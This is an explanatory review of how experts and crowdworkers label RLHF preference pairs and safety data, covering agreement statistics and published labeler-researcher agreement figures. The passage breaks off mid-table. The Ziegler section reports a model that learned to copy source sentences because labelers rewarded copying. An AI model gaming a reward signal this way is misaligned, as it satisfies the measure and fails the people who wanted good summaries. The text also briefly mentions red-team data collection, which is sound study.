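# Expert and Crowdworker Labels in Preference and Safety Data: Agreement, Errors and Fidelity to Policy

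## Who labels the data and how agreement is calculated

AI developers pay people to judge what language models write. Most of these judgments take one of two forms. For a preference pair, a rater reads two model answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. For a safety label, a rater decides whether a prompt or an answer breaks the developer's safety policy, the written rules on what a model may produce. Developers use these labels both to train models and to test them, so a bad label can harm both training and testing.

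Researchers usually judge the quality of labels by agreement, meaning how often different raters give the same item the same label. Developers often don't report it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of the major papers on training from human feedback, most of which reported no agreement statistics in their methods sections. The meaning of an agreement figure depends on who the raters were and which statistic the researchers chose.

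### How preference pairs and safety labels come about

In an invented example, a user asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit because of wear on the carpet. Answer A says this is illegal everywhere. Answer B explains that many places treat ordinary wear differently from damage, and suggests asking the landlord for an itemized list of deductions. The rater picks B. The dataset then records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as (x, y⁺, y⁻).

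Raters often give more detail than developers use in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a common five-point scale, on which the rater can mark A as much better, A as better, a tie, B as better or B as much better. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Developers still reduced the ratings to a two-way choice before training, so strong and slight preferences counted the same. Lambert also warns against treating the preferred answer as correct, because it only has to be better than the alternative. Both answers to a legal question, for example, could be wrong about the local law.

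From many such records the developer trains a reward model, a second model whose output is a single number for the quality of an answer. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

Here r is the reward model's score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher. Raters don't have to give absolute scores. The developer then trains the language model itself to write answers that score well. The reward model scores these answers in place of the raters, and it can score far more than people could read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference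 optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

Safety labels have a simpler form. Suppose a policy forbids answers that help anyone enter a building without the owner's permission. A user asks how to open a neighbor's garage door without the remote, and the model declines and suggests phoning the neighbor. A rater who judges only the answer marks it safe, but a rater who judges the whole exchange may mark it unsafe because of the request. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that many safety datasets have only one safe-or-unsafe label for a prompt and its answer together, and that raters can confuse judging the answer with judging the exchange even when the instructions ask about the answer alone.

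A developer can use safety labels to train a safety classifier, such as Llama Guard, which reads prompts or answers and flags the ones that break the policy. Researchers can also use the labels as a benchmark, a fixed set of items on which they score a model by how often its verdict matches the stored label. In either case, several raters may have labeled each item, and someone has to combine their answers into one label. According to Oesterling and colleagues, the typical solution is a majority vote, which keeps the label that most raters gave.

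### Who the raters are

A crowdworker does small tasks through an open online platform, is paid per task, and usually has no special training in the subject. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of labels for opinions in text, used a typical arrangement, recruiting 30 people through the platform Prolific and giving each 200 sentences.

Vendor contractors work for a company that sells labeling to AI developers, such as Scale AI or Mercor. The term doesn't indicate expertise, since a contractor may be a lawyer or have no relevant background at all. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor typically agree on long instructions with priorities and corner cases, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, for example over six weeks in a contract worth about $500,000. The early weeks are used to calibrate the raters, and the buyer can expect to discard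 a larger share of those batches than of later ones. Labels from the same person can therefore differ in quality between week one and week five.

"Expert" is the least settled word of all. It covers at least three groups:

- **Domain professionals** have a qualification in the subject. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 model answers to prompts about mental health.
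- **Trained annotators** have long practice in the labeling task, often as a developer's own staff, and need no professional qualification. The "expert" in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* was a PhD student who had done this kind of labeling before and had helped to curate the original labels.
- **Task authors** are the researchers or policy writers who set the task and know what it is for.

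Different kinds of expert know different things. A psychiatrist can recognize a dangerous reply to a suicidal user, but may not know which fiction about suicide the policy writer wanted to allow. A trained annotator may know every clause of the guidelines (the written instructions for applying the policy) and still miss a medical error. So a claim that "experts agreed" or "experts did better" is incomplete without the kind of expert.

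For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. All ten said they had to choose between experts, crowdworkers and AI, and this was by far the biggest decision in managing raters. They regarded human experts as the gold standard, but most said that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

The shortage of experts also affects gold labels, which researchers treat as correct when they check other labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes expert consensus or extensive quality control as the rigorous way to produce them. Because experts are expensive and hard to get, researchers commonly combine the answers of several ordinary raters instead. Harvey and colleagues call the result of such a vote a "silver label". A paper that reports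 "accuracy against gold labels" may have used either kind, so readers need to check which.

Developers have moved toward expert labelers, but the extent of the shift is unclear. Mercor says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported in January. They grade model work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics, and the company interviews applicants on their area of expertise. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a parallel change in research, where language models do the simple labeling that once required crowdworkers and scarce expert time goes to the difficult cases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) still treats crowdworkers as a standard source of labels. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, but that nobody outside the laboratories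 knows the exact mix of human and AI preference labels.

### Reliability, validity and policy intent

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. It includes agreement between raters and the consistency of a single rater who labels the same items again after some time. Researchers rarely check a single rater's consistency. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported such a test.

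Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is reliable but not valid, and raters can likewise agree on a wrong label. Checking validity requires a standard independent of the raters, such as a gold label. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out that without a reference standard, researchers often study only reliability.

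Safety labels should capture policy intent, which is the label that the policy's writers would give an item after careful thought. The text of the policy may not determine that label. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule against "offensive language" that leaves open whether a quotation in a lesson counts as a violation. The policy's writers may have a firm view on this, or may never have considered it.

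### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With three or more raters, researchers can average it over all pairs. It is easy to calculate and understand, but some matches happen by chance. Two raters who each pick between two labels by tossing a coin will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this luck:

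κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. For two labels, *Beyond kappa* calculates Pₑ by multiplying the two raters' rates of "safe", multiplying their rates of "unsafe", and adding the two products. The top of the fraction is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can also be negative, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives its lower limit as −Pₑ / (1 − Pₑ).

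For preference pairs, correcting for chance agreement adds little information. If the two answers appear in random order and ties aren't allowed, each rater will pick the left-hand answer about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50%, so kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one. For example, raw agreement of 73% gives a kappa of about 0.46.

Safety labels are another matter, because most items in a typical set may be safe. Suppose two raters label 100 items, each calls 95 of them safe, and they agree on 92. Only one set of counts fits:

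| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: safe** | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

When two raters each label 95% of items safe and 5% unsafe, their chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. If they actually agree on 92% of items, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. They agree only slightly more often than they would if each had assigned the same proportion of labels at random.

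Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or, after its cause, the prevalence paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* warns that it affects all measures of the kappa family. If raw agreement stays at 92%, kappa is 0.84 when each rater calls half the items safe, 0.75 when each calls 80% safe, 0.56 at 90%, and 0.16 at 95%. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plotted this relationship for raters of different skill and found that the paradox becomes evident once one label covers more than 60% of items.

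The low kappa is partly unfair to the raters, who matched on 92 items. But they agreed on only one of the nine items that at least one of them marked unsafe. Training a safety classifier requires examples of unsafe text above all, so for that purpose the low kappa is a more useful guide than the high raw agreement. The sensible course is to publish the whole table of counts, or at least the raw agreement, kappa and the share of unsafe labels together.

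Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Geijer and colleagues describe it as less sensitive to lopsided labels. When both raters use "safe" at the same rate, its chance term is the rate at which two random labels would *differ*, here 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. For the same 100 items, AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.91, while kappa is 0.16, so readers cannot directly compare an AC1 from one study with a kappa from another.

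Plain kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad, which doesn't suit an ordered scale. "A is much better" against "A is better" is a smaller disagreement than "A is much better" against "B is much better". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale with linear weights, a gap of one step counts for a quarter of the largest possible disagreement. With quadratic weights it counts for a sixteenth, so large gaps have more influence on the result. Studies should report which weights they used, because the same labels can give different kappa values under different weights.

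### Krippendorff's alpha and the ICC

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who have both labeled every item. Real labeling projects seldom meet these conditions, since dozens of people may each label a different part of the data and skip some items. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, but it needs the same number of ratings for every item and ignores any order among the labels.

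Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, missing labels, and scales of every type, from unordered categories to measurements. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would produce. Jafari and colleagues read a negative alpha as a sign of structured disagreement, in which raters diverge for reasons of their own. Alpha has the same weakness as kappa when one label dominates. Geijer and colleagues note that it also fails to distinguish a rater who is consistently stricter than the others from raters who are erratic.

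The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, suits numerical ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5 for the safety of an answer. Ratings vary for several reasons. Some answers really are safer than others, some raters are stricter than others, and some variation is noise. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance)

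The ICC is a family of formulas, and Geijer and colleagues insist that a reported ICC is impossible to understand without its settings. Two settings matter most for readers of labeling studies. The first is whether the ICC measures absolute agreement or consistency. If one rater always scores exactly one point lower than another, the consistency ICC is 1 because it leaves out the variance between raters, while the absolute-agreement ICC is lower. The second is whether the ICC describes a single rater or the average of several. Averaging reduces noise, so the average-rater ICC is always higher when the single-rater ICC is between 0 and 1. With three raters, a single-rater ICC of 0.40 becomes 3 × 0.40 / (1 + 2 × 0.40), or 0.67.

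An ICC also depends on how much the items differ in quality. If researchers pick answers that are all about equally good, the ICC falls even if the raters are just as careful. Methodologists therefore suggest a varied sample of at least 30 items, with at least three raters.

The most common scale for interpreting kappa, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, rates agreement below 0 as poor, up to 0.20 as slight, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial, and above that as almost perfect. Other fields have adopted it. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of tumor images, also treats 0.6 and above as substantial. Krippendorff set a stricter standard for alpha, requiring at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. For the ICC, Jafari and colleagues take 0.40 as the usual minimum.

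| Statistic | Suitable data | What it adds | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any labels | Nothing for chance | None in general use |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories | Correction for chance | 0.61 for "substantial" |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered categories | Partial credit for near misses | Often the same words as kappa |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale, gaps allowed | One measure for nearly all designs | 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions |
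| ICC | Several raters, numerical scores | Share of variance due to the items | 0.40 as a minimum |

These thresholds are conventions with no experimental basis. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey that found 22 published agreement statistics, many of them mathematically equivalent, and report that researchers have no settled threshold for "good" on any of them. The people they interviewed still often aimed for a high figure because reviewers expect one. Geijer and colleagues add that the same value can be sufficient in one setting and useless in another, and that kappas can rank studies only in broad terms. The verbal ratings can also mean very little. For the 100 safety labels above, the kappa of 0.16 is "slight", while the AC1 of 0.91 would be "almost perfect" on the same scale, although that scale does not apply to AC1.

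### What agreement implies about accuracy

Developers care about whether labels are right, and agreement bears on that only through assumptions. The simplest set of assumptions gives a neat formula. Suppose each item has two possible labels and one of them is correct. Suppose also that every rater is right with the same probability p on every item, and that one rater's errors have nothing to do with another's. Two raters then match in two ways. Both are right, with probability p × p, or both are wrong, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), since with only two labels two wrong answers are the same answer. So:

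agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. With agreement of 73%, the square root is √0.46, or about 0.68, which implies an accuracy of about 84%. Agreement is lower than accuracy because an error by either rater can break a match. Implied accuracy rises fastest when agreement is just above 50%. Agreement of 60% implies accuracy of 72%, and agreement of 80% implies 89%.

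Under the same assumptions, a majority vote is more accurate than a single rater. The majority of three raters is right if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.84, the sum is about 93%. A majority of five raters would be right about 97% of the time. In theory, then, a developer can increase accuracy by hiring more raters of ordinary skill, which is the main argument for having several crowdworkers label each item.

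The equation also has a second solution, in which raters are right only 16% of the time but still agree on 73% of items because they mostly share the wrong answer. The agreement figure alone doesn't rule this out. It is very implausible for an ordinary task as a whole, but it could happen on a group of items where the guidelines mislead almost everyone. Taking a majority vote on those items makes the labels less accurate.

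Each assumption can fail, and some failures matter more than others. Unequal skill between raters has a limited effect. Agreement of 73% is also consistent with one rater being right 95% of the time and the other about 76%, and their average accuracy is still close to 84%. In that case, though, the developer would do better to find the stronger rater than to count votes.

Shared errors are more serious. Lambert lists biases that people show when comparing answers, even without being told to, including a preference for long answers and certain kinds of formatting. If every rater picks a longer but worse answer on 10% of pairs, those pairs raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Differences in difficulty between items have a similar effect, because raters tend to make errors on the same hard items. In the extreme case, some items are obvious and everyone guesses on the rest. The table shows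 the accuracy in each of these cases, with agreement between two raters fixed at 73%.

| Assumption | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, independent errors, one right answer | 84% | 93% |
| Every rater makes the same mistake on 10% of items, with independent errors on the rest | 73% | 82% |
| 46% of items are obvious, and raters guess on the other 54% | 73% | 73% |

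In the last row, extra raters don't improve accuracy, because the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than a single guess. The figures of 84% and 93% are therefore close to a best case for two-way labels with 73% agreement. To find out which row applies, a developer has to compare the raters' labels with good gold labels, or at least check whether disagreement is spread evenly over the items or concentrated on some of them.

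The assumption of one right answer is hardest to defend for preference pairs. Two reasonable raters may disagree about which reply is better, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says of preference data in general. One wants a short answer about the carpet, and the other wants every exception. "Accuracy" has no meaning for such a pair until somebody states whose preference counts, and a majority of three raters records only which taste was more common among them. The assumption is easier to defend for safety labels when the policy's writers have decided on an item. Policy intent then supplies the one right answer that the formula needs, though the raters may still have no way to know it.

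## How often labelers agree with the researchers who set the task

Agreement among labelers doesn't show whether they understood the task as the researchers intended. Researchers can check this by labeling some of the same items themselves and counting the matches. OpenAI and Anthropic published several figures of this kind between 2019 and 2022, while they were developing RLHF for language models. The models are long out of date, but the figures are still among the few published comparisons between hired labelers and the researchers who set their tasks.

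### Four-way choices and copied summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages of fiction in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They called the Reddit task TL;DR. Labelers from Scale AI picked the best of four outputs at a time. They had short written instructions and about 100 example comparisons from the researchers.

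To measure agreement, the researchers sent 5% of the queries to five labelers each. Two researchers then labeled the same sample of 100 queries. They chose the same output 62% of the time when the task was to pick the happiest continuation ("sentiment") and 61% of the time on TL;DR, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

The paper gives two different sets of figures for how often the labelers agreed with the researchers. The main text reports 38% for sentiment and 46% for TL;DR. A table in the appendix lists those figures as agreement between labelers, and gives agreement between researchers and labelers as 44% for sentiment and 38% for TL;DR. The table is probably right, because it lists every pairing with its margin of error, and the figures in the main text seem to come from the wrong row. In both versions, the labelers agreed with the researchers far less often than the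 researchers agreed with each other.

On the summaries, the researchers could also see that the labelers had instead rewarded copying. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and 98% of the time on news articles. When three labelers compared its summaries with human-written ones, the majority preferred the model's for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary, by similar margins.

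Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for why labelers preferred copied sentences. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize false statements and didn't mention copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. They found 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The second explanation is that some labelers mainly checked for copying because it let them work faster. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers had evaluated something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

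The quality checks were poorly suited to catching this. Scale AI mixed test items into the work and removed freelancers who did badly on them, but it chose items on which several of its own trusted labelers agreed, and it only sometimes compared labels with the researchers' answers. A freelancer could therefore pass by sharing the trusted labelers' habits. The project also collected labels throughout the model's training, so a bad labeler's choices could reach the reward model before anyone noticed.

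### Closer contact with the labelers

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to the Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and changed how they collected the labels. They sent labelers large batches between rounds of training and worked much more closely with them. They defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", which made the researchers' own choices the standard for the task.

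The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labelers, then drafted instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training, where for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers, and later fired the weakest. The remaining labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or on video calls. Labelers also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post would miss. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by the pair, so they had less reason to rush.

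Labelers chose between two summaries, so random guessing would give 50% agreement. When a single model wrote both summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error are two and four points respectively, so the difference may be due to chance. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

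Two researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same heavily trained model and the sampling was set to produce varied text. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, where one summary was written by a model and the other by a person. When they had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.

Because the researchers discussed their labels, the 95% can't count as agreement between independent raters. Discussion may have exposed a detail that one researcher had missed, or one researcher may have given way to the other. If missed details were the more common cause, much of the ordinary disagreement was error that more thought could remove. This matters for safety labels too, since someone who helped write a policy may make a quick judgment that differs from the policy's intent.

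### Screened contractors and unguided crowdworkers

OpenAI next applied the method to general requests from users. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the resulting models, called InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing platform Upwork, after a screening test with four parts:

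- agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, for example because they were sexual, violent or political
- agreement with the researchers on the ranking of several model answers
- the quality of the candidate's own answers to delicate prompts
- the candidate's own account of the groups and topics for which they could recognize sensitive speech.

For the first two parts, the researchers aimed at 75% agreement but did not apply the cutoff strictly.

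The contractors who passed the screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors. These held-out labelers took no screening test and produced no training data, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. This result shows that people can agree with one another at this rate without being tested for agreement with researchers. The gap between the groups is well outside the margins of error, which are about one and a half points for each, but the groups may have judged different material, so it doesn't show that screening lowers agreement. Neither figure measures how often the labelers agreed with the researchers once the work had begun.

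In the same year Anthropic tried a looser approach. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one version of the task they picked the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

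The researchers didn't select workers by agreement either. They looked at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and judged how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They assumed that people who wrote well would also judge replies well.

When the researchers later labeled about 320 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. They called this agreement poor compared with the OpenAI studies. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. With 320 pairs, sampling error alone could move the result by about five points in either direction.

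Bai and colleagues told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", but the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. The section on safety guidelines covers later audits of this dataset by other researchers.

### Why the figures don't rank the laboratories' labelers

The figures of 38%, 63%, 72.6% and 77% are not directly comparable because they measure different things, as the next table shows. The table's last column corrects for chance in the same way as kappa, assuming that raters couldn't choose a tie.

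| Study | Who was compared | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, TL;DR | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Researcher and labeler | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
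| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened labelers | 2, from rankings | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened labelers | 2, from rankings | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

The number of options strongly affects raw agreement. Researchers judging Reddit summaries agreed with each other 61% of the time on four options in 2019 and 73% on two in 2020, but these rates are nearly the same after correcting for chance. Corrected agreement between researchers and labelers on the same kind of summary rose from 0.17 to 0.54, or from 0.28 if the main text of the 2019 paper is right. This is the best evidence in the group that training and close contact help. The two projects also differed in their models, pay and selection of labelers, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

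The way a study handles ties also affects the agreement it reports. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of clear pairs and on 50% of pairs where the answers are almost equally good, and one pair in five is of the second kind. Their overall agreement is 74%, but it rises to 80% if the researchers leave out the near-ties, even though the labels are the same. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons where either person was indifferent. Bai and colleagues kept a pair only if the crowdworker had expressed more than the weakest preference, which removes pairs the workers found nearly tied but not those that only the researchers did. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at once and encouraged ties. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and one misjudged answer can affect eight of them.

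The difficulty of the pairs alone could explain the whole spread. In the 2020 study, agreement between researchers differed by about 15 points between the hardest and easiest comparisons, and the gap between Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 77% is 14 points. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged open-ended conversations on any subject, where people can reasonably want different things, while the labelers in 2020 judged short summaries against a list of criteria.

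### What happens when researchers select raters by agreement

Screening further complicates the comparison, because it selects people for high measured agreement. Suppose 100 candidates would each match the researchers on 70% of pairs in the long run, and they take a test of 20 pairs with a pass mark of 16, or 80%. About 24 of them would pass by luck, with an average score of about 83%. In their later work they would still match the researchers on about 70% of pairs, so a project that reported their test scores would overstate their agreement by about 13 points.

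Real candidates differ in how often they agree with the researchers, and one who agrees 90% of the time passes this test about 96% of the time. So screening also raises agreement in later work. But a candidate can fail through carelessness or considered disagreement, and the score doesn't show which. This is acceptable when the researchers have the authority to decide the right answer, as they did for the Reddit summaries. It is a problem when a developer wants to know what users in general prefer, because the test removes people who disagree with the researchers.

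*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a test for 16 annotators who compared long research reports written by AI. Each annotator had to match at least 80% of the gold labels on 20 practice pairs and then discuss the results with the lead annotator. The researchers had agreed on the gold labels after long discussion. They wanted all the annotators to read the four criteria in the same way, without imposing a single taste, and they let the annotators decide how to weight the criteria.

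There is little evidence that stricter selection leads to better models. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of workers who agreed less often, their reward model didn't improve. Removing labels that workers had given with low confidence made it worse. The project had dismissed its weakest labelers before these tests, so the results don't show that selection is useless. They suggest that beyond some point a developer loses more from having fewer labels than it gains from more consistent ones.

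Researchers can also apply an agreement rule to finished work. For *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a team at Peking University hired annotators through a local company. Of about 200 candidates, the team kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of its answer key. The company's reviewers checked each batch of labels, and the researchers then sampled at least 10% of it. They accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels, and two researchers had to approve a rejection. They didn't require 100% agreement because that was unrealistic and too expensive, and might have pushed their own biases into the data.

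The annotators nevertheless agreed with one another on only 69% of judgments about helpfulness and 66.5% of judgments about safety. Two people who each match a fixed set of two-way labels on 90% of items must agree with each other on at least 80%, because each differs from those labels on only 10%. So the 90% can't be how often researchers labeling the pairs blind would have chosen the same labels as the annotators. The researchers may have looked at each label and approved it if it was defensible, which is an easier standard. The company's reviewers may also have corrected labels before the researchers saw them. Either way, a 90% acceptance rule is not comparable with the 77% from 2020.

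Dai and colleagues also found that agreement depends on the question. When they asked for one overall preference instead of separate judgments about helpfulness and safety, agreement between annotators fell to 61.7%, and the researchers' approval rate fell from at least 90% to below 80%.

Published figures of this kind from 2025 and 2026 are rare, and recent papers may give only the threshold. For example, in the image-generation paper *HPSv3* (2025), 9 to 19 raters, whom the paper calls experts, scored each image, and the researchers set a threshold of 0.9 for agreement among the raters. Thresholds like this one and the 80% for the research reports are conditions for admitting people or data, and they don't measure how often labelers and researchers would agree on ordinary work. Nobody outside the laboratories can therefore say whether today's professional labelers agree with the researchers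 more often than the contractors of 2020 did.

### Testing the accuracy formula on real labels

The study by Stiennon and colleagues also allows a rough test of the formula that converts agreement into accuracy. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs. If their errors were independent, each labeler was right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three about 92% of the time. A researcher who was also right 83% of the time would then match a single labeler on 72% of pairs and the majority on about 78%. In the actual data, on the pairs that enough labelers had judged, the researchers matched a single labeler on 72% and the majority on 77%.

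The prediction is close, but that is weak evidence unless other assumptions about errors give worse predictions. The table compares four such assumptions. In all four, labelers agree with each other 72% of the time, and researchers and labelers are equally accurate except where they share a mistake.

| Assumption | Researcher matches one labeler | Researcher matches a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
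| All errors are independent | 72% | 78% |
| 44% of pairs are obvious, and everyone guesses on the rest | 72% | 72% |
| All labelers make the same mistake on 10% of pairs, but researchers don't | 64% | 69% |
| Labelers and researchers all make the same mistake on 10% of pairs | 72% | 77% |
| **Reported result** | **72%** | **77%** |

The result is evidence against pure guessing on the hard pairs, since a majority vote would then bring no improvement. It is also evidence against a large mistake shared by the labelers but not the researchers, because the labelers would then have agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. The TL;DR labelers of 2019 may have shown that pattern. That paper's appendix reports that they agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time, as one would expect if many of them were looking for copied sentences. But the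 second figure has a margin of error of five points, and on the sentiment task the labelers agreed with the researchers more often than with each other.

Bai and colleagues' largest reward model, trained only on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which is another sign that some errors average out. A model trained on many people's labels works somewhat like a majority vote, because it can learn what their choices have in common without reproducing all of their individual errors.

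The first and fourth assumptions predict results only one point apart, which is too small a difference to decide between them. Yet a mistake that everyone makes on a tenth of the pairs would lower the majority's accuracy from 92% to 81%. This test can't detect a misreading that labelers and researchers share, because the researchers' labels contain it too. For the Reddit summaries this risk was limited, since the researchers' judgment defined the task and they could be wrong mainly by overlooking something in the post. The risk is greater when researchers check safety labels against a policy that other people wrote, because they can misread the policy in the same way as the labelers.

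## Why raters disagree about preference pairs

The accuracy formula treats every disagreement between two raters as a mistake by one of them, but raters can disagree about a preference pair for other reasons. They may want different things from an answer, in which case both labels are right. Or a rater may have no settled preference and pick whichever answer appeals at that moment, so the same rater might pick the other one tomorrow. Two papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning, one from 2025 and one from 2026, each argue for one of these explanations.

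### How often raters split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets of answers to open-ended requests, most of which came from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four crowdworkers from a pool of 189 recruited through Prolific. They picked the better answer or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five of roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers hired through Scale AI. They scored each answer separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The paper treated the difference between the two answers' scores as the preference, and counted a gap of two points or more as significant.

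A pair counted as diverging if the raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

The published version of HelpSteer2 shows much higher agreement because its makers filtered the labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports an initial weighted kappa of 0.465 for the helpfulness scores. Removing raters who often disagreed with the others raised it to 0.706, and further filtering raised it to 0.791. The vendor and the researchers discarded about half of the labels, keeping only the three that agreed best on each answer. Zhang and colleagues restored the discarded labels because they wanted to study disagreement.

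A split among several raters is weak evidence of different tastes. If every pair had one right answer and each of four raters accidentally missed it 12% of the time, at least one would dissent on about 40% of pairs, close to the MultiPref figure. Disagreements are harder to explain as mistakes on close calls when raters have significant preferences in opposite directions. This happened on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

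### The causes that researchers found

To find out why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four groups. Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Group | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
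| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
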